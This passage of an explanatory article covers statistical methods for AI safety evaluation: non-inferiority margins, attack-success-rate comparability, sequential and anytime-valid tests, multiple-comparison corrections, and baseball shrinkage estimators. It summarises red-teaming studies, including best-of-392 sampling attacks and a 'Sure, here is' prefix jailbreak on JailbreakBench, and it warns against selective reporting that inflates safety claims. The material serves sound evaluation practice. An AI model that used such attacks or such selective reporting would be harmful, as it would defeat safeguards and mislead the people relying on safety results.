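Kaplan also describes a worrying change that a small test couldn't confirm. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 78.6% afterwards. The 8.5-point drop was within the noise, but the test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. Earlier research had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the drop may well be real.

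People often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no change. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Singh looked at 16 public claims that a compressed AI model was as good as its original, and none came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

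A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a margin m, and the testers have to reject that. They calculate a confidence interval for the new model's failure rate minus the old model's, and the new model passes if the whole interval lies below m. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual method with a two-sided 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error at the upper end.

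If both models have the same true rate p, the number of trials per model for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a 1% failure rate and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 1,220 trials per model (6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.0001). Suppose the testers run 1,225 trials per model and the old model fails 12 times. If the new model also fails 12 times, the upper end of the interval is 0.65 points, so the new model passes. It also passes with 15 failures, where the upper end is 0.94 points, but not with 16, where the upper end is 1.03 points.

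*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval instead, which raises the requirement to about 1,555 trials per model. The formula also assumes that the new model is exactly as safe as the old one. If the new model's true rate is 1.25%, it is still within the margin, but showing this with 80% power takes about 2,445 trials per model. Singh points out that the required number of trials grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

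### Choosing the margin

With a 1% baseline, a margin of one percentage point allows the new model's failure rate to double. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a typical margin of 8 percentage points in medical trials that used a difference in proportions, but the median margin was 20% of the control group's rate. For a 1% failure rate, a 20% margin would be 0.2 points and would require about 30,600 trials per model.

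The margin should be the smallest deterioration that would matter to users. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that it should equal the smallest improvement worth detecting, because the size of difference that matters shouldn't depend on which claim the researchers want to make. For a 1% baseline and a difference of half a percentage point, the two claims require broadly similar numbers of trials, with about 3,680 per model to detect the improvement and 4,900 to rule out the deterioration.

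Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one just large enough for the model to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data and describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be. When nobody set a margin beforehand, such a limit is still more informative than "no significant difference".

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the non-inferiority margin. In the *FutureBench* comparison, the Passage-first format led DeepSeek-V3 to adopt more false answers. The upper end of the 90% interval for that increase is about 2.8 percentage points, so the format would still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points.

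Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed here. Singh's formula for paired prompts replaces 2p(1−p) with the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails. If both models fail 1% of the time and half of each model's failures are on prompts that both fail, that share is 1%, and a test with a one-point margin needs about 620 prompts instead of 1,220.

Singh uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence, the claim that a model is neither better nor worse by more than the margin, but the resulting sample sizes are too small. In one example, Singh compares two compressed versions of a model on mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 17.66% of the problems were discordant, and Singh calculates that a two-point margin would need 2,730 problems for 80% power. That many problems give only 60% power, because the test can fail at either end of the margin. The equivalence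 formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* uses 1.28 in place of 0.84, which raises the requirement to about 3,780. Singh's formula doesn't have this error when the claim is one-sided, that a new model is not worse.

Even a convincing non-inferiority result covers only the overall failure rate. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as its original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. A new model can likewise match the old one's failure rate while failing on requests the old one handled safely.

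### When two attack success rates can be compared

These tests account for chance, but they can't make two rates comparable if the rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The true rates must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate must validly measure its true rate. Testers comparing two models therefore need the same attacks, the same number of attempts per request, a judge that is equally accurate for both models, and requests that represent the same target population.

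The number of attempts can greatly affect an attack's reported success rate. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an established one. The new attack generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the established attack generated one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt will work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the two figures provide little evidence about which attack is better.

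Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, generating 50 responses to each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort a comparison between models. If two models each fail 1% of attempts, one tested once per request will have a failure rate of about 1%, while one tested 50 times per request will have at least one failure on about 39% of requests.

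Using the same attacks on both models isn't always fair. Testers who developed their attacks against the old model will have kept the ones that worked on it. A new model could do better on those prompts just because it has different weaknesses. It is fairer to use attacks chosen without reference to either model, or to give testers the same time and resources to attack each one.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Both models need the same judge, but the comparison can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In their hypothetical example, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected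 observed rates are 46% and 60%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, therefore requires the judge to have the same rates of correct and false alarms for both models.

Kaplan is more optimistic about judges. If a judge has the same biases when it rates a model before and after a change, those biases cancel out in the comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. It is reasonable to assume the biases are the same for two versions of one model that write in much the same way, but much less so for models from different developers, whose refusals may look different.

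The requests also have to represent the harm the testers care about. The 160 requests in the no-attack experiment came from an earlier study, which had labelled them as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political category, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that refused all ten would have a lower attack success rate than one that answered only the two harmless ones, but it would be no safer.

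Dropping requests after the test can also change the target population. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare how often models produced malicious content in response to 1,377 prompts. Some of the models had content filters that blocked certain prompts. The paper reports one analysis that accounts for the filters and another limited to the 637 prompts that every model completed. The first is the relevant one for people who will use the models with their filters on. The second compares the models without their filters, but only on prompts that no filter blocked, which may well be the less dangerous ones.

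## Stopping early and making many comparisons

A fixed sample size, such as the 384 trials for comparing 2.5% with a known 5%, assumes that testers look at the results only at the end. But *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models can read price charts, points out that testers who pay for each query routinely stop early because of budget limits or interim results. Stopping when the money runs out does no harm if the timing has nothing to do with the model's results. Stopping because the results look good raises the false-alarm rate, the chance of declaring a model better than the baseline when it isn't.

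### Five looks at the same model

If a tester plans 59 trials against the 5% baseline, sees a failure and carries on to 93, the model gets a second chance to pass. If it fails again, the tester can go on to 124 trials, where two failures are allowed, and so on. On its own, each test has a false-alarm rate just under 5%, but every extra chance raises the overall rate.

| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% failure rate has passed by now |
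|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Published figures for medical trials are similar. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, report that testing at the 5% level gives a false-alarm rate of 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites a simulation in which researchers looked after 10 observations and then up to four more times, adding 10 observations each time, and had a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. The red-team example has a lower rate partly because its first batch is the largest, so the later looks mostly re-examine the same trials.

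Wetterslev and colleagues also describe an early positive result from four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest, which together suggested 17% fewer deaths (p = 0.05). For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling. An interval adjusted for repeated looks at the data would have run from 37% fewer deaths to 12% more. When a fifth trial was added, the combined result was no longer significant.

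Testers who want several looks can plan them and use a stricter threshold at each. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because each look includes the trials from earlier looks. In 1977, Richard Peto suggested requiring p < 0.001 at each of four early looks and keeping the usual 5% threshold for the final one. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most 5.4%, but only a very large difference can stop the test early.

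### Wald's test: a look after every trial

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that allows a look after every single trial. It is called the sequential probability ratio test, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. The tester names two failure rates, here 5% (no better than the baseline) and 2.5%, and keeps track of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at 2.5% than at 5%. On a logarithmic scale, each trial adds a fixed amount:

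$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.975}{0.95} = +0.026 \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.025}{0.05} = -0.693$$

The running total starts at zero, and testing continues until it reaches one of two limits. The limits depend on α, the accepted chance of choosing 2.5% when the true rate is 5%, and β, the accepted chance of the opposite mistake. With α = 5% and β = 20%, they are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln 16 = 2.77 \qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \ln 0.21 = -1.56$$

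The tester concludes that the failure rate is 2.5% if the total reaches 2.77, or 5% if the total falls to −1.56. A model that never fails reaches the upper limit after 107 trials. One failure cancels about 27 passes, so a model that fails once reaches it after 135 trials.

| Failures so far | Decide for 2.5% at trial | Decide for 5% if the latest failure comes by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | – |
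| 1 | 135 | – |
| 2 | 163 | – |
| 3 | 190 | 23 |
| 4 | 218 | 50 |
| 5 | 246 | 78 |

A model with no failures passes Wald's test after 107 trials, compared with 59 in the fixed test that allows no failures. Wald's test requires a longer clean run because it lets a model recover from early failures.

The average length of a test is the average final total divided by the average change per trial. For a model at 2.5%, the total rises by an average of 0.975 × 0.026 − 0.025 × 0.693, or 0.0080, per trial. It ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, for an average of 1.91, so the average length is about 238 trials. For a model at 5%, the same calculation gives 134. The fixed design needs 384 in either case, so the average saving is 38% for the first model and 65% for the second. The true averages are somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that the total stops exactly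 on a limit, and a failure can carry it well past the lower one.

The saving is an average, and a single run can last longer than 384 trials. Wetterslev and colleagues suggest that this is why medical researchers rarely adopted the test. By the same approximation, the average length of a run peaks at about 257 trials, for a true rate near 3%, so they overstate the problem when they write that the test is bound to continue indefinitely if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. A tester can also set a cap in advance and report "undecided" on reaching it, which can't increase the false-alarm rate.

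A decision for 2.5% is evidence against a true rate of 5% only if the baseline's rate is known and the trials are independent. It doesn't show that the true rate is 2.5% or lower, because a model with a true rate of 3% would get the same decision about 62% of the time.

### Results that stay valid whenever testing stops

We can also read the test as a series of bets against the claim that the new model is no better than the baseline. A bettor starts with $1. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.975/0.95, or about 1.026, and each failure halves it. If the true failure rate is 5%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls such winnings an e-value. Larger winnings are stronger evidence against the claim.

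In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore check the results as often as they like, stop for any reason, and declare an improvement if the money has reached $20. With no failures, reaching $20 takes 116 trials, nine more than Wald's limit. Testers can also resume after stopping. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values computed at different times can be multiplied together, whereas p-values become invalid if earlier results decide when testing stops.

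The guarantee holds even if the failure rate varies, as long as every trial of a model no better than the baseline has at least a 5% chance of failure given the results so far. Near-copies of a prompt the model has just passed break this condition. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles dependent results by grouping them into independent blocks and betting on each block as a whole.

The choice of 2.5% still affects power. Against a model with a true rate of 4%, the bettor tends to lose money, even though the model is better than the baseline. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by re-estimating the failure rate before each bet, using only earlier results. They want to find weaknesses, so they bet that the system falls below a required standard on some group of inputs, and the auditor can choose each new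 case after seeing the result of the last. In one experiment they audited a system that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The standard was 83% agreement with human annotators, and the system reached 88% overall but only 58% in its worst category.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' tests reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. That was enough because the weak spots fail so often, but it would not be enough to show that a failure rate is low. They also found that auditors with a poor search strategy often passed a system with a serious weakness. The statistics were correct, since the system had passed that particular audit, but passing was weak evidence that the system was robust.

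A confidence sequence gives an upper bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops. The tester bets against every possible failure rate at once and rules out a rate once the winnings from betting against it reach $20. After 100 clean trials, the upper bound is 7.3% if the tester spreads the bets evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 100%, compared with 2.95% for a fixed-length test. Spreading them over rates from 0 to 5% lowers the bound to 4.5%, but the tester has to choose that range before starting.

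### Choosing which prompt to run next

Early results can also guide which prompts get the remaining trials. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed set of prompts, each with its own probability of a refusal. They model each probability with a beta distribution and update it after every response. An algorithm then runs the prompt expected to most reduce uncertainty about a summary figure, such as how many of the prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

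They tried this on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each request told the model to start its answer with "Sure, here is". The researchers collected at least 100 responses to every request, then simulated many evaluations by sampling from those responses. At the 95% threshold, their method saved no responses compared with going through the requests in turn. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer responses.

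The threshold matters because the model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time. With the method's starting distribution, it takes about 38 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate is above 95%, so almost every request needs a long run. For a threshold of 80%, nine refusals are enough, and the algorithm can soon move on to the few doubtful requests. On three other benchmarks, where results varied more between prompts, the method needed 43% to just over 50% fewer responses.

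For a safety test, the method's main use is finding weak spots. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that at least one JailbreakBench request is refused less than 2% of the time, which an average over 100 requests would hide. But the algorithm only chooses what to run next. It provides no stopping rule and no limit on the false-alarm rate. Its estimates also don't extend to requests outside those 100. Using Bayesian methods doesn't by itself solve the stopping problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions.

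### Ten checkpoints and one clean record

Testing many models once creates the same problem as testing one model many times. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints (versions of a model from different points in training), each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs 50 trials on each. Each checkpoint has a 7.7% chance of having no failures, so the chance that at least one has none is 1 − 0.923^10, or 55%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports "no failures in 50 trials", the statement is true, but the usual upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate is misleading.

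Even when one checkpoint is better than the others, a clean record may not identify it. If nine checkpoints have a true failure rate of 5% and a tenth has a rate of 1%, the nine together produce 0.69 clean records on average and the tenth produces 0.61, so more than half of all clean records would come from the nine worse checkpoints.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten checkpoints, each has to beat the baseline at the 0.5% level, which takes 104 trials without a failure instead of 59. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, below 5%.

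Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer improvements. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5%/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its limit.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 5%/m, finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The table applies the three methods to five invented p-values, each from comparing a checkpoint with the baseline.

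| Checkpoint | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts only A, Holm accepts A to C, and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts A to D. False-discovery control suits a search for leads, such as checking 60 categories of harm to see where a new model has changed. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false findings by chance. A decision to release a model needs the stricter protection, because one false alarm is enough to release the wrong model.

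The number of comparisons depends on the claim. Comparing ten checkpoints with a baseline takes ten tests, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that comparing K models with each other takes K(K − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten models. The count must include comparisons that the testers made but didn't report. Chandrahas therefore corrected for all 36 pairs among nine models, although the published ranking highlights only the eight pairs of adjacent models. Three of those eight differences were not significant after Holm's correction.

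Using a correction for multiple comparisons may matter more than which one testers choose. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations of 3 to 20 models. For yes-or-no results, Bonferroni separated the best model from all the others in 21.0% of cases and Holm in 21.9%. Both had an average family-wise error rate of 2.3%, well below the permitted 5%. For tests with at least 30 prompts, Arawjo generally recommends Romano-Wolf, which resamples the data to account for models sharing the same prompts. But it can give too many false alarms when any model has fewer than five "yes" results or fewer than five "no" results, which is typical of safety tests. In that case Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's.

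### Testing the winner again

A correction for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of wrongly claiming that a checkpoint beats the baseline, but the winner's observed rate still makes it look better than it is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They studied what happens when developers try many prompts for a model, keep the one that scores best and report its score on the same questions. In their experiments, this could change which setup appeared worth deploying. Their solution is to choose the prompt using some of the questions and score it on the others.

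The simplest remedy for a safety test is to run new trials on the selected checkpoint and report only those. Testing ten checkpoints with 50 trials each, then running 59 new trials on the winner, takes 559 trials, compared with 1,040 if every checkpoint needed 104. If the winner is no better than the 5% baseline, it has a 4.8% chance of passing the second test, however many checkpoints it beat in the first. A developer who hopes to confirm a rate of 2.5% should plan for 384 new trials instead of 59. Another remedy is to move each observed rate towards the group average.

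The new trials need new prompts, because the winner may have been lucky with the old ones. The developer also gets only one attempt. If the winner fails and the runner-up then gets its own 59 trials, the false-alarm rate rises again, so a developer who wants that second chance should plan from the start for two tests at 2.5% each.

### What to fix in advance

Medical researchers write these choices into a protocol before a trial begins. McPherson asked for the protocol to set the number and timing of looks, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that it also specify the methods for handling repeated looks. The plan for a red-team test should state the baseline rate, the improvement worth detecting and the accepted error rates. It should also state when testers will look at the results, what will make them stop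 and the maximum number of trials. If there are several models, it should list the comparisons, the correction for multiple comparisons and the size of the confirmation test.

The plan also has to define what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure. A tester who drops a "bad" prompt after seeing the model fail on it, or switches judges because a verdict seems harsh, gives the model another chance to pass, and none of these corrections account for that. If the testers have to change these rules during the test, they can treat the results so far as exploratory and restart the count with new prompts.

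## How sports analysts separate talent from luck

In the FanGraphs comparison, the ten best hitters of the first half of 2019 kept only about a third of their lead in the second half. Analysts would like to know that fraction in advance. It depends on how much the players' true talents vary and how much luck affects a half-season record.

### Splitting the variance

A player's observed average is true talent plus luck. Luck helps good players no more than bad ones, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

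$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{talent}) + \frac{v}{n}$$

Here n is the number of turns at bat per player. The luck variance of a single turn is v, which for a yes-or-no result is the binomial p(1−p), averaged over the players. Longer records reduce the luck term and leave the talent term alone. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from talent:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent}) + v/n} = \frac{n}{n+K}, \qquad K = \frac{v}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent})}$$

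The regression constant K is therefore the variance of luck in one turn, v, divided by the variance of talent. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* gives the example of an imaginary league of 11 hitters whose true on-base percentages (the share of turns in which they reach base) run in even steps from .300 to .350. The talent variance is 0.000275 and v is about 0.219, so K is about 800. The table shows the results for records of different lengths in points (thousandths), the unit baseball uses for averages.

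| Turns at bat per player | Standard deviation of observed averages | Reliability | Remaining uncertainty about one player's talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 points | 0.11 | 15.6 points |
| 400 | 29 points | 0.33 | 13.5 points |
| 800 | 23 points | 0.50 | 11.7 points |
| 3,200 | 19 points | 0.80 | 7.4 points |

The players' true talents have a standard deviation of 16.6 points. After 100 turns, the standard deviation of their observed averages is three times as large, and most of the players who look like stars or failures are not.

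The best estimate of a player's talent is a weighted average in which the player's own record gets a weight equal to its reliability:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+K}\times\text{own average} + \frac{K}{n+K}\times\text{group average}$$

A hitter in this league who reaches base 40 times in 100 turns has an observed average of .400. The group average is .325 and his own average gets a weight of 100/900, so his estimate is .333. FanGraphs' method of adding K average turns to the record gives the same answer, (40 + 260)/900. If the gaps between the hitters were twice as wide, the talent variance would be four times as large, K would fall from 800 to 200, and his estimate would be .350.

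The last column of the table is the standard deviation of talent multiplied by √(1 − reliability), and it falls slowly. At 800 turns, the player's record and the group average carry equal weight, but the uncertainty is still about 70% of what it was before the player's first turn. Pemstein and Dolinar's *A New Way to Look at Sample Size* puts error bars around the shrunken estimate instead of the observed average. When a player's record is extreme, the error bars may not include the observed average.

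### Measuring reliability when talent is invisible

To measure reliability, analysts check whether players who do well in one part of their record also do well in another. The split-half method puts each player's odd-numbered turns in one group and the even-numbered ones in the other, then calculates the correlation between the two averages across all players. The luck in one half has nothing to do with the luck in the other, so only talent can make them agree. With h turns in each half, the expected correlation is

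$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent}) + v/h} = \frac{h}{h+K}$$

This is the reliability of half a record. To get the reliability of the whole record, analysts use the Spearman-Brown formula, which follows from replacing h with 2h:

$$\text{reliability of the whole} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If two halves of 50 turns each have a correlation of 0.50, K is 50 and the full 100 turns have a reliability of 0.67. In general, the estimate of K is h(1 − r)/r, where h is the number of turns in each half and r is the correlation between the halves.

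Derek Carty used this shortcut in a 2011 study of hitters for Baseball Prospectus, a baseball analysis site. For each statistic, he calculated correlations at about 15 record lengths, used each one to estimate the length at which the correlation would reach 0.50, and averaged the estimates. He also assigned turns to the halves at random, because odd and even turns might systematically share ballparks or opponents. The method failed for stolen-base success rate. The correlation stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 however many attempts he included, so the implied K ranged from 30 to 450. If reliability doesn't rise with the length of the record, either n/(n+K) is the wrong model or the data are too noisy to show the rise.

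Different ways of halving a record give different correlations. Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to judge whether an exam measures anything consistently, avoids the choice. It equals the average of the split-half reliabilities over every possible split, after the Spearman-Brown correction. The formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum s_i^2}{s_t^2}\right)$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance between players in their results on turn i, and $s_t^2$ is the variance of their totals. If all the players were equally good, the totals would vary only as much as the separate turns do when added together, so the ratio would be about 1 and alpha about 0. Real differences in talent push a player's results in the same direction turn after turn, which makes the totals more spread out.

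For yes-or-no results, alpha becomes the Kuder-Richardson formula 20. Formula 21 adds the assumption that every turn is equally hard, and then needs only the mean M and variance of the players' totals:

$$\text{KR-21} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{M(n-M)/n}{s_t^2}\right)$$

In an invented example, hitters with 100 turns each strike out 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Luck alone would produce a variance of 20 × 80/100 = 16, but the observed variance is 49. KR-21 gives a reliability of 0.68, so K is about 47.

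### What Carleton's thresholds mean

The thresholds that FanGraphs lists come from a 2012 study by Russell Carleton, who applied KR-21 to 311 batters' records from 2003 to 2011. Strikeout rate reached a reliability of 0.70 at 60 turns, on-base percentage at 460 turns, and batting average at 910 at-bats (turns that don't end in a walk or in one of a few other ways). Writers began to say that a statistic "stabilizes" at its threshold, and some took a player's average at face value once he had passed it.

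Reliability does not jump at the threshold. Carty had already made this objection to an earlier version of the study, pointing out that an analyst learns almost exactly as much from 99 turns as from 100. Pemstein and Dolinar likewise conclude that reliability is a spectrum and rises a little with every extra turn.

The player's own record and the group average should get equal weight at 0.50, where n = K, not at 0.70. At 0.70, the player's own record should get 70% of the weight, and solving n/(n+K) = 0.70 gives K = 0.43n.

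| Statistic | Carleton's threshold for 0.70 | Implied K | Implied K without the halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeout rate | 60 turns | 26 | 51 |
| On-base percentage | 460 turns | 197 | 394 |
| Batting average | 910 at-bats | 390 | 780 |

Carleton chose a reliability of 0.70 as his threshold because its square is about one half. In a follow-up article for Baseball Prospectus, he wrote that performance at the threshold is therefore still 50% noise. But reliability is already a share of variance, so at 0.70, talent accounts for 70% of the variance in players' records and luck for 30%. Squaring would be right for the correlation between players' observed averages and their true talents.

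Carleton's thresholds are probably too low by a factor of two, which is why the table includes the last column. Pemstein and Dolinar explain that he found the number of turns at which the formula gave 0.70 and then halved it. Carleton defended the halving in a comment on their article, arguing that a formula that splits 300 turns into halves compares samples of 150, so its result describes 150 turns. But Cronbach's alpha and KR-21 already adjust the result to the full 300 turns. The Hardball Times raises the same objection.

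Carleton's own data support his critics. If a record of 60 turns had a reliability of 0.70, two blocks of 60 turns by the same players should have a correlation of about 0.70. If K is 51, the correlation should be 0.54. Carleton compared consecutive blocks of 60 turns and found a correlation of about 0.50, which he took as a warning about using the thresholds for prediction. Real changes in the players may explain some of the gap between 0.70 and 0.50, but most of it disappears once the halving is removed.

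Carty's figure for strikeouts is higher still, at 100 turns. An error in K has a limited effect on the estimate, however. If a hitter strikes out in 30 of 100 turns in a league that averages 20%, his estimated true rate is 27.9% with a K of 26, 26.6% with 51 and 25% with 100. All three are more sensible estimates than 30%, and they differ from each other by less than luck typically shifts a 100-turn record.

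K also depends on which players are in the group. Carleton's method required at least 2,000 turns per batter, and players who last that long are mostly good. Pemstein and Dolinar found that restricting a sample to such players narrows the spread in talent and so lowers reliability. Mixing high-scoring and low-scoring eras raises reliability, because differences between eras look like differences between players.

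A player's talent also changes over time. The Hardball Times simulates its 11 hitters with small random changes in talent every day, and pulls them slightly towards the middle so that the league doesn't spread out. A hitter who is exceptional today will on average be a bit less so later, so averaging talent over 100 days lowers its variance from 0.000275 to 0.000257. Projecting the next 100 days instead of tomorrow therefore raises K from about 800 to about 850. Real on-base percentages from 2000 to 2016 show a similar narrowing, with an estimated talent variance of 0.000962 over single months and 0.000910 over whole seasons.

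### Eighteen batters in 1970

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) gave the classic demonstration that shrinkage works. They took 18 major-league batters who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and used those records to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season. They chose the cutoff date so that the group would include Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be a hard test of the method.

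The method comes from a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. It estimates how much to shrink from the data themselves. In the version that shrinks towards the group average ȳ, a player with observed average y gets the estimate

$$\bar y + c\,(y-\bar y), \qquad c = 1 - \frac{(k-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where k is the number of players and σ² is the luck variance of one player's average. The group average was .265, so σ² was .265 × .735/45, or 0.0043. The squared distances of the 18 averages from .265 add up to 0.0825, which gives c = 0.21. Each player kept about a fifth of his distance from the average. Clemente, who had started at .400, got an estimate of .294.

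In a 1977 article, *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, Efron and Morris reported that the total squared error for all 18 players was 0.077 for the raw averages and 0.022 for the James-Stein estimates, 3.5 times smaller. Most of that improvement comes from not relying on each player's raw average, since predicting .265 for everyone would have given a total of about 0.024. Luck alone would scatter averages over 45 at-bats with a standard deviation of 66 points, and the observed standard deviation was only 70 points, so the averages showed very little difference in talent for any method to detect.

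To see why shrinkage reduces the total error, consider a weight w on the player's own average and 1 − w on the group's. The expected squared error, averaged over the players, is

$$w^2\,\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{talent})$$

Increasing w, the weight on the player's record, adds error from luck but reduces the error from ignoring real differences between players. The sum of these two errors is smallest when w equals the reliability, and it is then the reliability multiplied by σ². With a reliability of 0.21, shrinkage should remove about 79% of the error in the raw averages. Efron and Morris's figures show a reduction of 71%.

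James and Stein proved a stronger result. If the luck in each average is normally distributed with the same known variance, and there are at least four players, shrinking the averages towards the group average gives a lower expected total error than using the raw averages, whatever the players' true talents are. Statisticians call this Stein's paradox because it holds even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated. If those quantities are very far apart, though, c is close to 1 and the gain is tiny.

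The theorem is about the total error across all players, so the estimate for an individual player can still be worse than his raw average. The James-Stein estimate was closer than the raw average for 16 of the 18. One of the other two started at .222 and hit .226 for the rest of the season, but his James-Stein estimate was .256.

That player was unlucky, but shrinkage systematically misjudges truly exceptional players, because it pulls their estimates towards the group even though they belong far from it. With these numbers, if a batter's true average is more than about 80 points from .265, the James-Stein estimate will be less accurate, on average, than his own record. Clemente was close to that limit, hitting .346 for the rest of the season. His raw average was 54 points too high, and the James-Stein estimate was 52 points too low.

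An analyst who wants the best predictions for a whole team should accept larger errors on a few outliers, because the gains on everyone else outweigh them. An analyst who cares about a single player has to ask whether anything besides the record being analyzed suggests that the player is exceptional. If something does, it is usually better to choose a more suitable comparison group. Clemente, for example, had already won several batting titles by 1970, so nobody needed to treat him as a random draw from 18 hitters. Efron and Morris also proposed a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from the player's own record, which protects outliers but gives up some overall accuracy.

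### The 2005 season

Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, studied a much less tidy case than eighteen players with equal records. The paper takes all 567 major-league players who had at least 11 at-bats in the first three months of the 2005 season and uses their records to predict the averages of the 499 who also had at least 11 at-bats in the remaining three months.

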